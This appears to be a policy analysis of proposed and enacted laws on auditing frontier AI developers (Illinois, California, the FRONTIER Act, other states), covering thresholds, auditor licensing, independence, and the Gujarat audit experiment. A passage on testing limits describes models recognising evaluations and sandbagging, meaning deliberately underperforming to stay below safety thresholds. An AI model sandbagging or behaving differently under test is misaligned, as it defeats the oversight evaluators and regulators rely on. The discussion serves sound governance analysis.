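Suppose a rival, Rowan, promised to apply safeguards once a model scored 30%. Its model scores 40%, and Rowan releases it without the safeguards. Rowan fails its compliance audit and could face a civil penalty in Illinois, although its model is less dangerous than Juniper's. A law that only enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Publication reduces this problem somewhat, since outside experts can read Juniper's threshold and criticize it.

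Juniper would be treated differently under the framework for legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. An evaluator would review the developer's risk report, judge the report's rigour and redactions, and independently assess the main dangers. Starting from the developer's report saves work, but it may also lead the evaluator to accept the developer's view of which threats matter.

### Deciding what risk is acceptable

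The FRONTIER Act would set a standard for adequacy assessments. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A federally licensed IVO would apply this standard to each very large developer, examining its framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only in-house.

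The result could depend heavily on the estimated chance of a disaster, which is uncertain. Suppose a model brings its users $2 billion in benefits a year, and an IVO estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that it will contribute to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the benefits are 20 times as large and the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 1 in 20, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and the model fails. With no track record to go by, the IVO would have few facts for choosing between the two estimates.

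The bill does not require this arithmetic, and its definition does not explain how to weigh deaths against economic gains. The definition also does not address how benefits may go to a company and its customers while the risk falls on everyone. Because it compares total benefits with total risk, a very useful model such as Juniper could pass even if a cheap extra precaution would have made it much safer. The under secretary could fix some of these problems, because the bill has the office set minimum requirements for assessments.

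According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the same sponsors' June draft had IVOs check both compliance and adequacy twice a year at every large frontier developer. The July bill lets an ordinary auditor check compliance once a year and reserves the IVO assessment for very large developers. This saves other large developers money, but any of them could keep a weak framework as long as it met the federal minimum.

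### What tests of the model leave out

Everyone in the Juniper example accepted the test result, but real results are less certain. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can, while one who fails has shown only that those particular attempts didn't work with the time and access available.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a short test with ordinary access will miss abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, meaning skilled effort to get the best performance out of a model. Testers may need to write better instructions, connect the model to other software, train it further or let it compute for longer. A criminal group with six months can try more of these methods than an evaluator with three weeks. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a short test appropriately claims only that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system could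 reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Testers can get closer to the worst case by examining a version without safeguards, which shows what users could do if the safeguards failed.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested, as the California working group reported in 2025. This matters because a model might sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly to stay below a safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can investigate sandbagging if they have months to work and some access to the model's internals. Without that access, a tester can't easily tell a weak model from one that is sandbagging.

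In the 2026 testing incidents, Claude models made the opposite error by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Together with the working group's finding, this suggests that a model's behavior in a test can depend on whether it treats the setting as real.

Test results also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. A developer can change a model's standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use without training a new model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot cannot carry out a cyberattack, and a month later the developer lets it run code and browse the web. The finding was correct but no longer describes the product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to make a result last longer when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max in 2025. It projected how capable OpenAI's later models would be, based partly on what OpenAI privately told METR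 about its plans.

An evaluator who tests one model also learns little about the rest of the company. Developers also have research versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the company stores its model weights carelessly, a thief could run a well-tested model without any of its filters.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, with model tests as one part of the evidence. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from thorough audits. But their reasoning is sound, since no model test can show who can override a safety decision. An auditor who never tests a model, however, has to trust the developer's results, and the Illinois act does not expressly require any testing.

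### Which companies the rules cover

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all combine a measure of computing with a measure of money.

- **Illinois:** more than 10^26 operations in training, and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
- **FRONTIER Act, large:** the computing threshold is the same, and over the previous 36 months the developer and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
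- **FRONTIER Act, very large:** the 36-month figures rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.
- **Anthropic's proposal:** the developer trains models with more than 10^25 operations, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The sponsors' text of the bill gives the computing threshold as 10 times 26 operations (260), evidently a misprint for 10^26.

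Three hypothetical companies show how the rules differ. Alder is a young research lab, Birch is a supermarket chain that trained its own model, and Cedar is an established AI company.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Total revenue, last calendar year | $200 million | $40 billion | $9 billion |
| Total revenue, last 36 months | $300 million | $110 billion | $14 billion |
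| Revenue from AI, last calendar year | $200 million | $50 million | $9 billion |
| AI spending, last calendar year | $2 billion | $600 million | $12 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $25 billion |
| **Illinois** | No audit | Annual audit | Annual audit |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit and IVO assessments |
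| **Anthropic's proposal** | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Alder avoids the Illinois audit because it has few customers, although it has spent $4 billion on AI. This is a weakness in a revenue test, since a lab can train a dangerous model before it sells much. The bill and Anthropic's proposal cover Alder because they also count spending.

Cedar meets every test, but Birch meets only some. Illinois counts all of a company's revenue, so Birch has to hire an auditor largely because of its grocery sales. Under the bill, Birch's revenue is far above the threshold for a very large developer, but its AI spending is too low to qualify. Anthropic's proposal excludes Birch entirely because it counts only revenue from AI.

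The $5 billion figure for very large developers covers three years, so it averages about $1.7 billion a year, a little over three times the Illinois threshold of $500 million a year.

All these rules use computing as a rough measure of danger. If a competitor built a model as capable as Cedar's with 8 × 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, neither Illinois nor the bill would cover it, however much money it made, but Anthropic's lower threshold would. Brundage and colleagues add that the computing used in initial training is becoming a poorer guide, because much of the improvement in models now comes from later training and from letting a model compute for longer as it answers. Illinois and the bill count the later training but not the computing used to answer.

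Legislators use such figures because they are easy to administer and let companies predict whether a law will apply to them. A threshold based on what a model can do would reflect the danger more directly, but it would require testing the model first, and tests can miss abilities.

The figures will need updating. The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if unremarkable models came to need more than 10^26 operations. But if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing, the threshold should fall, and only Congress could lower it. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be needed. In Illinois, a state agency can recommend changes in the annual reports it must produce from 2029, but changing the figures would require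 a new law because they are set in the statute.

### How often to examine a developer

Illinois requires an annual audit, but the audit clause does not specify what period the audit covers or when the auditor must finish. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of conduct under the Illinois framework rules to examine. The first reports may cover little unless developers schedule their audits for late in the year.

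An annual audit can also reveal a failure long after it happens. Suppose a developer releases a model in March without running a test it had promised, and its auditor reports each January. The public learns of the omission ten months later, when the company may already have replaced the model. The audit could still lead the company to fix its procedures, but it could not prevent any harm the model had already caused.

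Checking twice a year shortens the delay, while a check before each release can prevent the harm. But frequent audits add costs and can hold up releases. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that their lightest audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from a few weeks to a few months. A developer with six major releases a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million to audit all six beforehand. That is less than 1% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million a year, so the wait would probably bother it more than the fees. The next level of audit might cost $1 million or more and takes at least months, which is too slow to repeat before every release.

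Someone also has to decide which updates count as a release. Under the bill, a change is substantial if it alters a model's deployment enough to require a new risk assessment. Examples include adding a feature and publishing the weights. A developer in a hurry would have reason to classify a change as minor.

Under the bill, compliance audits are annual. The IVO decides how often to report on adequacy, but must do so at least every six months. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. If an IVO concludes that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the under secretary and the developer within seven days.

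Anthropic's proposal would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card when they release a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards. It would also require them to engage an evaluator "regularly", but it doesn't define the term, so a developer could interpret the duty loosely unless an agency set an interval.

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for product changes between visits. Homewood and colleagues, who deal only with compliance, suggest a review every 12 months even in their most thorough version. The two recommendations are compatible. An annual compliance audit is reasonable because the records of a March release should still exist the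 following January, although an assessment of how dangerous that model is may be badly out of date by then.

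## Deciding who may act as an auditor

A law that requires an audit has to settle who is fit to do one. Illinois chose the lightest method, a sentence in the statute requiring the auditor to be competent. California has passed laws for a public register and official designation of auditors. The bills *H. B. No. 628* (Ohio General Assembly) and *SF 4636* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026) would create state licences, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal one. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets out a small pilot program.

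| Measure | Who decides | Entry test | Grounds for removal | Fee for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Demonstrated competence | None | None |
| California AB 1405 (register) | Government Operations Agency | Supplying the required information | Any violation of the act | Annual, no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme |
| California SB 813 (designation) | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Procedures due by January 1, 2028 | None in the act |
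| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | An approved application, with no more than five places | Ineffective or misleading checks, breach of the agreement with the state, lack of independence, harm caused by poor methods, or the public interest | None in the act |
| Ohio and Minnesota bills (state licence) | Attorney general in Ohio, commerce commissioner in Minnesota | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | A misleading plan, failure to follow it, lost independence, obsolete methods, or harm from a verified model | Enough to cover the state's costs |
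| FRONTIER Act (federal licence) | Under secretary of commerce | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Much as in Ohio, with a defence for IVOs that gave proper warning | None in the licensing provisions |

### Leaving the choice to the developer

An Illinois developer can choose its auditor without state approval. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in outside specialists could meet this test. A new firm founded by former safety researchers might know more about the subject but have little experience as an employer. The act doesn't specify how much experience is enough, and no official has to decide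 this before the audit begins.

Illinois also keeps no list of approved auditors, so it has no way to remove a bad one. The attorney general could presumably argue that a developer with an obviously unqualified auditor had not obtained the audit the act requires, but only after the audit had taken place. Readers of the audit report can judge the auditor for themselves, because the act requires the report to name the personnel involved and describe their methods. This approach costs the state almost nothing and does not exclude capable new auditors, but it relies heavily on developers wanting an auditor whom outsiders will respect.

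### California's register

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open the register on its website, and the ban on unregistered audits starts on that date.

The ban applies to a "covered AI audit", which the text on CalMatters defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. The definition is not limited to frontier models, so it could include an audit of a bank's loan software if a state law regulated that software. An evaluator that only tests what models can do would probably not need to register.

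To register, an auditor has to give the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

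The act doesn't require auditors to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience to register. The agency will publish what auditors submit, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers can therefore compare auditors' stated methods, except for any trade secrets the auditors have redacted, but can't assume the state has found those methods sound.

Most of the requirements apply after registration. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" and assign people who together have the necessary skills. They must also meet independence rules and keep their records for at least ten years. Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. These disclosures would help readers avoid false reassurance, but the act requires the auditor to give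 the report only to the company it audited.

The agency will depend on complaints to find bad auditors. Any individual can report misconduct through its website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency can then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but only after the auditor has had written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. This system could easily miss a lenient audit, because the auditor gets paid, the company gets a good report and neither has a reason to complain. The auditor's junior staff may be the most likely to report one.

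Licensed accountants still have to register, but they count as meeting the act's rules on independence and report content if they follow their profession's own rules. These include the California Accountancy Act and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

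The exemption means accountants don't have to follow two sets of rules. They must still be competent to do the work they take on, because the institute's code also requires it. But a board that usually deals with accountants would have to judge whether a firm knew enough about AI.

The ban may need clearer wording. It applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, which could include a company's internal audit staff, but the act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. The agency could use its power to write regulations to clarify the point before 2029.

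### A year of audits without a register

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on January 1, 2028, a year before California must have its register in place. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened enrollment on January 1, 2027. Under the final version, the first Illinois audits will probably take place before any state has a list of AI auditors.

AB 1405 is unlikely to disrupt those audits. It exempts any audit required by another law that becomes operative before "the effective dates of this chapter". If that phrase refers to the start of registration in 2029, the exemption applies because the Illinois duty begins earlier. If it refers to the date the act takes effect, the exemption might not apply, because most California laws take effect on the January 1 after signing, according to GovBuddy, and that could come before the Illinois duty. An Illinois audit may fall outside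 the act anyway, since the registration form covers only audits under California law.

An auditor that has checked under the Illinois law whether a developer follows its framework has done most of the work of checking the same thing under California's SB 53. From 2029, an auditor that wants to sell an opinion on both will have to register.

The larger effect may be on standards, because a few firms will have finished at least one round of audits by the time the register opens, and newcomers will probably copy their procedures. Thorough first audits would give California tested methods to draw on, but if those audits are superficial, the "widely recognized industry standards" that AB 1405 requires auditors to follow could be low.

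### Designation in California

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the application requirements by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin. Applicants will have to submit evidence of their qualifications, a response to each criterion, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. They must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

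The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has technical experts on staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. This requires much more of the agency than the register does. For example, an official judging a proposed test for biological risk needs to understand the biology or consult someone who does.

The act relies on working groups for that knowledge, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors are likely to notice if one company tries to shape the criteria around its own methods, but they are less likely to object to criteria that would be easy on all of them.

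The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider poor adherence to standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold confidential details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and changes to its funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation.

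The deadline applies to the rules, not to the first designation. A developer looking for its first Illinois auditor in early 2028 may therefore find California's criteria useful but have no approved auditors to choose from. From 2029, an IVO that wants to conduct covered audits in California will also have to join the AB 1405 register.

### Licences and trials in other states

The Ohio and Minnesota bills are very similar, and both would base licensing mainly on the applicant's plan. The applicant chooses which risks to verify and, for each one, proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. The plan also covers what developers must do, how the IVO will monitor them and when it will withdraw its approval. If the plan is adequate for only some of the risks, the licence covers only those. For example, a firm might get a licence to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm,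 but not whether they help with fraud.

Both bills make verification voluntary for developers but encourage it with a presumption against liability if a verified model injures someone through a risk that the IVO had checked. In Ohio, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence to overcome the presumption.

The state must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO has verified causes a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, although officials may allow time to fix the problem. An acceptable level of risk is rarely zero, so even a careful IVO will eventually approve a model that hurts someone. If an IVO has verified 50 models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing such a harm in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This gives an IVO a reason to verify fewer models, or only those that hardly need checking.

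Both bills let an IVO update its methods as soon as it notifies the state, which then has six months to object. Minnesota would have its commissioner delegate licensing to an advisory council, and Ohio would let its attorney general do the same. Council members could not work for AI companies or directly own shares in them, which may rule out many of the people who know the technology best.

Minnesota's bill also has a House version, introduced on March 23, 2026 (LegiPlex, *Minnesota House Bill HF4544*, 2026). The House commerce committee took it up on April 7 (FastDemocracy, *HF 4544*, 2026).

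Connecticut went further by enacting its scheme. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* dates the enactment to May 27, 2026. The pilot, one section of SB 5, runs from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030 and also covers harms to data privacy. Applicants submit a plan much like Ohio's, and each approved IVO signs an agreement with the state that defines its scope and minimum standards.

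The Connecticut General Assembly made IVOs harder to remove than the Ohio bill would. The commissioner may remove an IVO over a harm only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, and even then doesn't have to. Connecticut also gives developers less in return for verification than the Ohio bill would. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO verified its model, but it can't use that evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

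The state must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 18 months after it starts. Approving the IVOs and finding companies to volunteer will take up part of that time, so the evaluators may have few results to study. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, published by the Connecticut business association CBIA, lists the pilot as a source of uncertainty for developers.

VPAP's *SB384* (2026), an entry on a bill-tracking site, shows that Virginia's legislators also started with a proposal to license IVOs, in this case through the state's information technology agency. The General Assembly instead directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to conduct a feasibility study. The study covers the size of the risks, the availability of measurable metrics, existing standards, ways to tell whether precautions work, other states' practices and the cost. Doing the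 study before licensing anyone is sensible, because a state can't judge whether an IVO's plan is adequate if nobody knows how to measure the risk. The Ohio bill leaves each applicant to propose a measure and the attorney general to decide whether it is good enough.

### A federal licence

The FRONTIER Act combines the least and the most demanding of these requirements. Its compliance auditors need only the competence that Illinois requires, while the IVOs that assess adequacy need a licence.

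An applicant for the licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The plan would cover the applicant's methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, how its methods would keep up with the technology, and how it would make developers correct problems. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences.

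Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, as under Ohio's, an IVO could lose its licence over a model that turned out to be inadequately protected. Unlike Ohio's, the House bill lets the IVO keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find.

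The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms could insure themselves against a claim for a billion-dollar disaster. But a careless IVO would also be immune, so the threat of losing its licence would have to deter carelessness, as lawsuits do in other professions.

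The sponsors allowed for a shortage of IVOs. A very large developer would not have to hire one until a year after the under secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client. Developers would therefore not be required to hire an IVO when none was available, but slow licensing would postpone the assessments indefinitely. Congress would be able to see the delay because the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entering the market.

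### Competition between verifiers

The IVO model grew out of work on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no money from corporations. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* is an account of a February 2026 workshop at which Hadfield gave the keynote. It argues for the model on the grounds that governments are too slow and lack the expertise to regulate AI alone, and that their rules tend to focus on procedure instead of results. It adds that companies that regulate themselves don't consistently put the public first.

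Under the model, a government decides what results it wants, such as a low rate of some injury, and licenses several private bodies to check whether AI products achieve them. The bodies compete for clients, so each has a reason to find better or cheaper tests. Developers take part because verification may win them customers, legal protection or insurance. Fathom expects competition under this model to raise standards.

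Licensing private verifiers could also produce a race to the bottom, because developers choose their own verifier. Suppose one licensed verifier, Heron, spends four months on each product and rejects a third of them, while another, Wren, takes three weeks and approves nearly everything. If both approvals give the same protection in court, a developer that only wants the protection will go to Wren, and Heron will have to relax its tests or lose business. A developer selling to hospitals might still prefer Heron, but only if the hospitals know that Heron's review is stricter.

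Licensing is supposed to prevent this by letting the regulator remove verifiers like Wren, but the regulator has to notice the leniency first. That is easiest when the harm is common. If Wren approves chatbots that often give dangerous medical advice, injured users will soon come forward. But if it approves weak precautions against a biological attack, years may pass without an incident, and Wren's record will look as good as Heron's.

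Fathom accepts part of this argument. Its article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, and that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one". The article also reports that Anthropic's June proposal includes safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

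Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be separate, but under the Ohio, Minnesota and Connecticut bills, an IVO applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the state approves it. Two IVOs could hold licences for the same risk with different definitions, and a developer could choose the looser one. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by defining acceptable risk in the statute, although its definition is vague.

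### Who could do the work today

The most likely candidates are accounting firms, specialist evaluators and research nonprofits, and each lacks something the others have. Accounting firms know how to sample records, test internal controls and sign an opinion that others will rely on, but few of their staff have tried to elicit hidden abilities from a language model. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have that skill, but they are small and have less experience checking a whole company against a legal standard. Nonprofits such as SaferAI have compared developers' published frameworks, but without access to the companies' internal records.

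The obvious answer is a combined team, which the laws allow. Illinois counts experience with contractors, and the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment but hold it responsible for the whole.

Audits under the frontier laws do not require many people. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for six months, the work would occupy 40 people full time for a year. But auditors must understand frontier models, and developers are competing to hire people who do. California's register covers audits of any AI system that a state law regulates, so demand for auditors there could be far larger.

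Participants in the Fathom workshop said the market for AI assurance "has not yet materialized at scale". Demand from industry was weak, and investors were reluctant to fund a business that had not shown it could grow. The Illinois duty will create some demand, whereas demand under a voluntary scheme depends on whether developers see enough benefit in joining.

Standards for how to conduct an audit are more developed than standards for what is being audited. The accountants' attestation standards, for example, cover how to gather evidence and report on it, but not how safe a model has to be. Connecticut asks applicants to explain how their methods align, where appropriate, with guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization.

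Evaluators also need to agree on the setup they use to test a model. According to Fathom, OpenAI stressed in guidance published in May 2026 that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and computing budget it is given. Two competent evaluators could test the same model with different tools and reach opposite conclusions. Without a common setup, a regulator comparing two applicants' results won't know whether a difference comes from the models or the test methods.

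### The business groups' objections

During the legislative debate, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet argued that the auditing profession barely existed, and that California should rely on established standards bodies and avoid duplicating other states' rules. BSA | The Software Alliance, another trade group, repeated much of this after the bill was signed, arguing that California should build on national and international work "rather than create a separate regime that adds fragmentation" (MLex, 2026).

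The final laws address some of these concerns. SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing standards, to align its criteria with them where practicable, and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. It also relies on an existing agency and its working groups instead of the small commission the Chamber had criticized. AB 1405 gives auditors more than two years to prepare. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so a shortage of auditors would not stop a company from releasing a product in California.

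The Chamber and TechNet have a stronger argument about competence. Trade groups had asked for certified auditors, and a register that any auditor can join by supplying information does not certify anyone. Supporters can reply that the register at least shows who offers audits and by what methods, which nobody can easily find out now. It also lets the state remove the worst auditors. SB 813 could add a test of quality, but only for auditors that choose to apply.

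OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California laws, according to MLex, while continuing to press for federal standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company would prefer Congress to set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Without a federal law, he said, California could help set the rules.

Auditors could still face duplicate approval processes. If the Ohio and Minnesota bills passed, a firm that wanted to work in all four states would apply to Ohio's attorney general, Minnesota's commerce commissioner, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection and California's agency, which would require separate applications for the register and for designation. Each could judge the same methods differently. The evaluation of Connecticut's pilot must recommend legislation for recognizing other states' approvals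 where that would be useful.

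## Keeping the auditor independent of the company that pays

A competent auditor may still be lenient with a client it wants to keep. Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the following year. The act bans fees that depend on the result, so an audit firm with three clients that each pay $1 million a year would earn this year's $3 million whatever it reported. But if a harsh report drove one client away, the firm would lose a third of its income the next year, and other developers might avoid it too.

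Being paid by the company it audits can bias an auditor even if no one offers a bribe. Many audit decisions are close calls, such as whether a test that ran two weeks late is a "material deviation" that the report must describe. An auditor who settles each doubt in the client's favour may sincerely believe the final report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories can no longer choose their auditors.

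Gujarat introduced outside audits of its more polluting factories in 1996. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

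The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
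- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not which readings they would cover.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

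Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up data to show plants as narrowly compliant.

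Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

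About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research centre that runs policy experiments, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system strongly influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

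The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found it less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits may do less to change behaviour in Illinois, where the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

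### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced the changes together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether random assignment alone would have worked or how much the re-checks contributed.

The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the system depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements, even an auditor assigned at random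 would have a reason to skip them.

Pollution is also much easier to re-check than AI risk. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. A second AI auditor can likewise look up whether a developer ran a promised test before release, and can often run the test again. But the Illinois auditor must also assess whether senior staff have enough power to enforce the company's rules, and two careful auditors could disagree about that. Paying auditors for agreeing with a re-check would work badly for such judgments, because it would reward guessing the conventional answer.

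The Gujarat market also had dozens of audit firms selling a cheap, routine service, whereas frontier AI will probably have a few firms selling an expensive one. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that US experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator watching. They cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The conflict of interest therefore also exists outside Gujarat, but the 80% figure does not show how much a similar reform would improve AI audits.

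### Who chooses and pays under the AI laws

None of the main state laws and bills on AI audits, nor the FRONTIER Act, takes the choice of examiner away from the developer.

| Measure | Who hires the examiner | Main protection against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random, with money from a central pool | Re-checks, then pay for accuracy |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest in each other, no pay that depends on the result |
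| California AB 1405 | The audited company | No interests that would impair independence, no auditing one's own work, limits on job moves |
| California SB 813 | The assessed company | No pay that depends on the result, freedom from the company's control |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from approved IVOs | The state can remove an IVO that lacks independence |
| Ohio and Minnesota bills | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Independence from the AI industry |
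| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | No financial interest in each other |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Independence from the AI industry, disclosure of funding |

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has one, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an audit firm that also sells the developer consulting services worth several times the audit fee. It is also unclear how the ban applies to individual staff. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which suggests that someone with a conflict may take part as long as the report mentions it. Readers will see these disclosures unless the developer can justify redacting them.

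AB 1405 has more detailed rules. The text on CalMatters bars a registered auditor from evaluating its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's release procedure could not later audit that procedure. The act does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, but such a fee would probably break its general rule against interests that impair independence.

Only SB 813 among the state laws addresses the size of the fee. It lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", according to GovBuddy's copy of the act. This should stop a developer from rewarding a lenient IVO by overpaying it. But in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for honest work, and the rule would not help if AI audits became as cheap.

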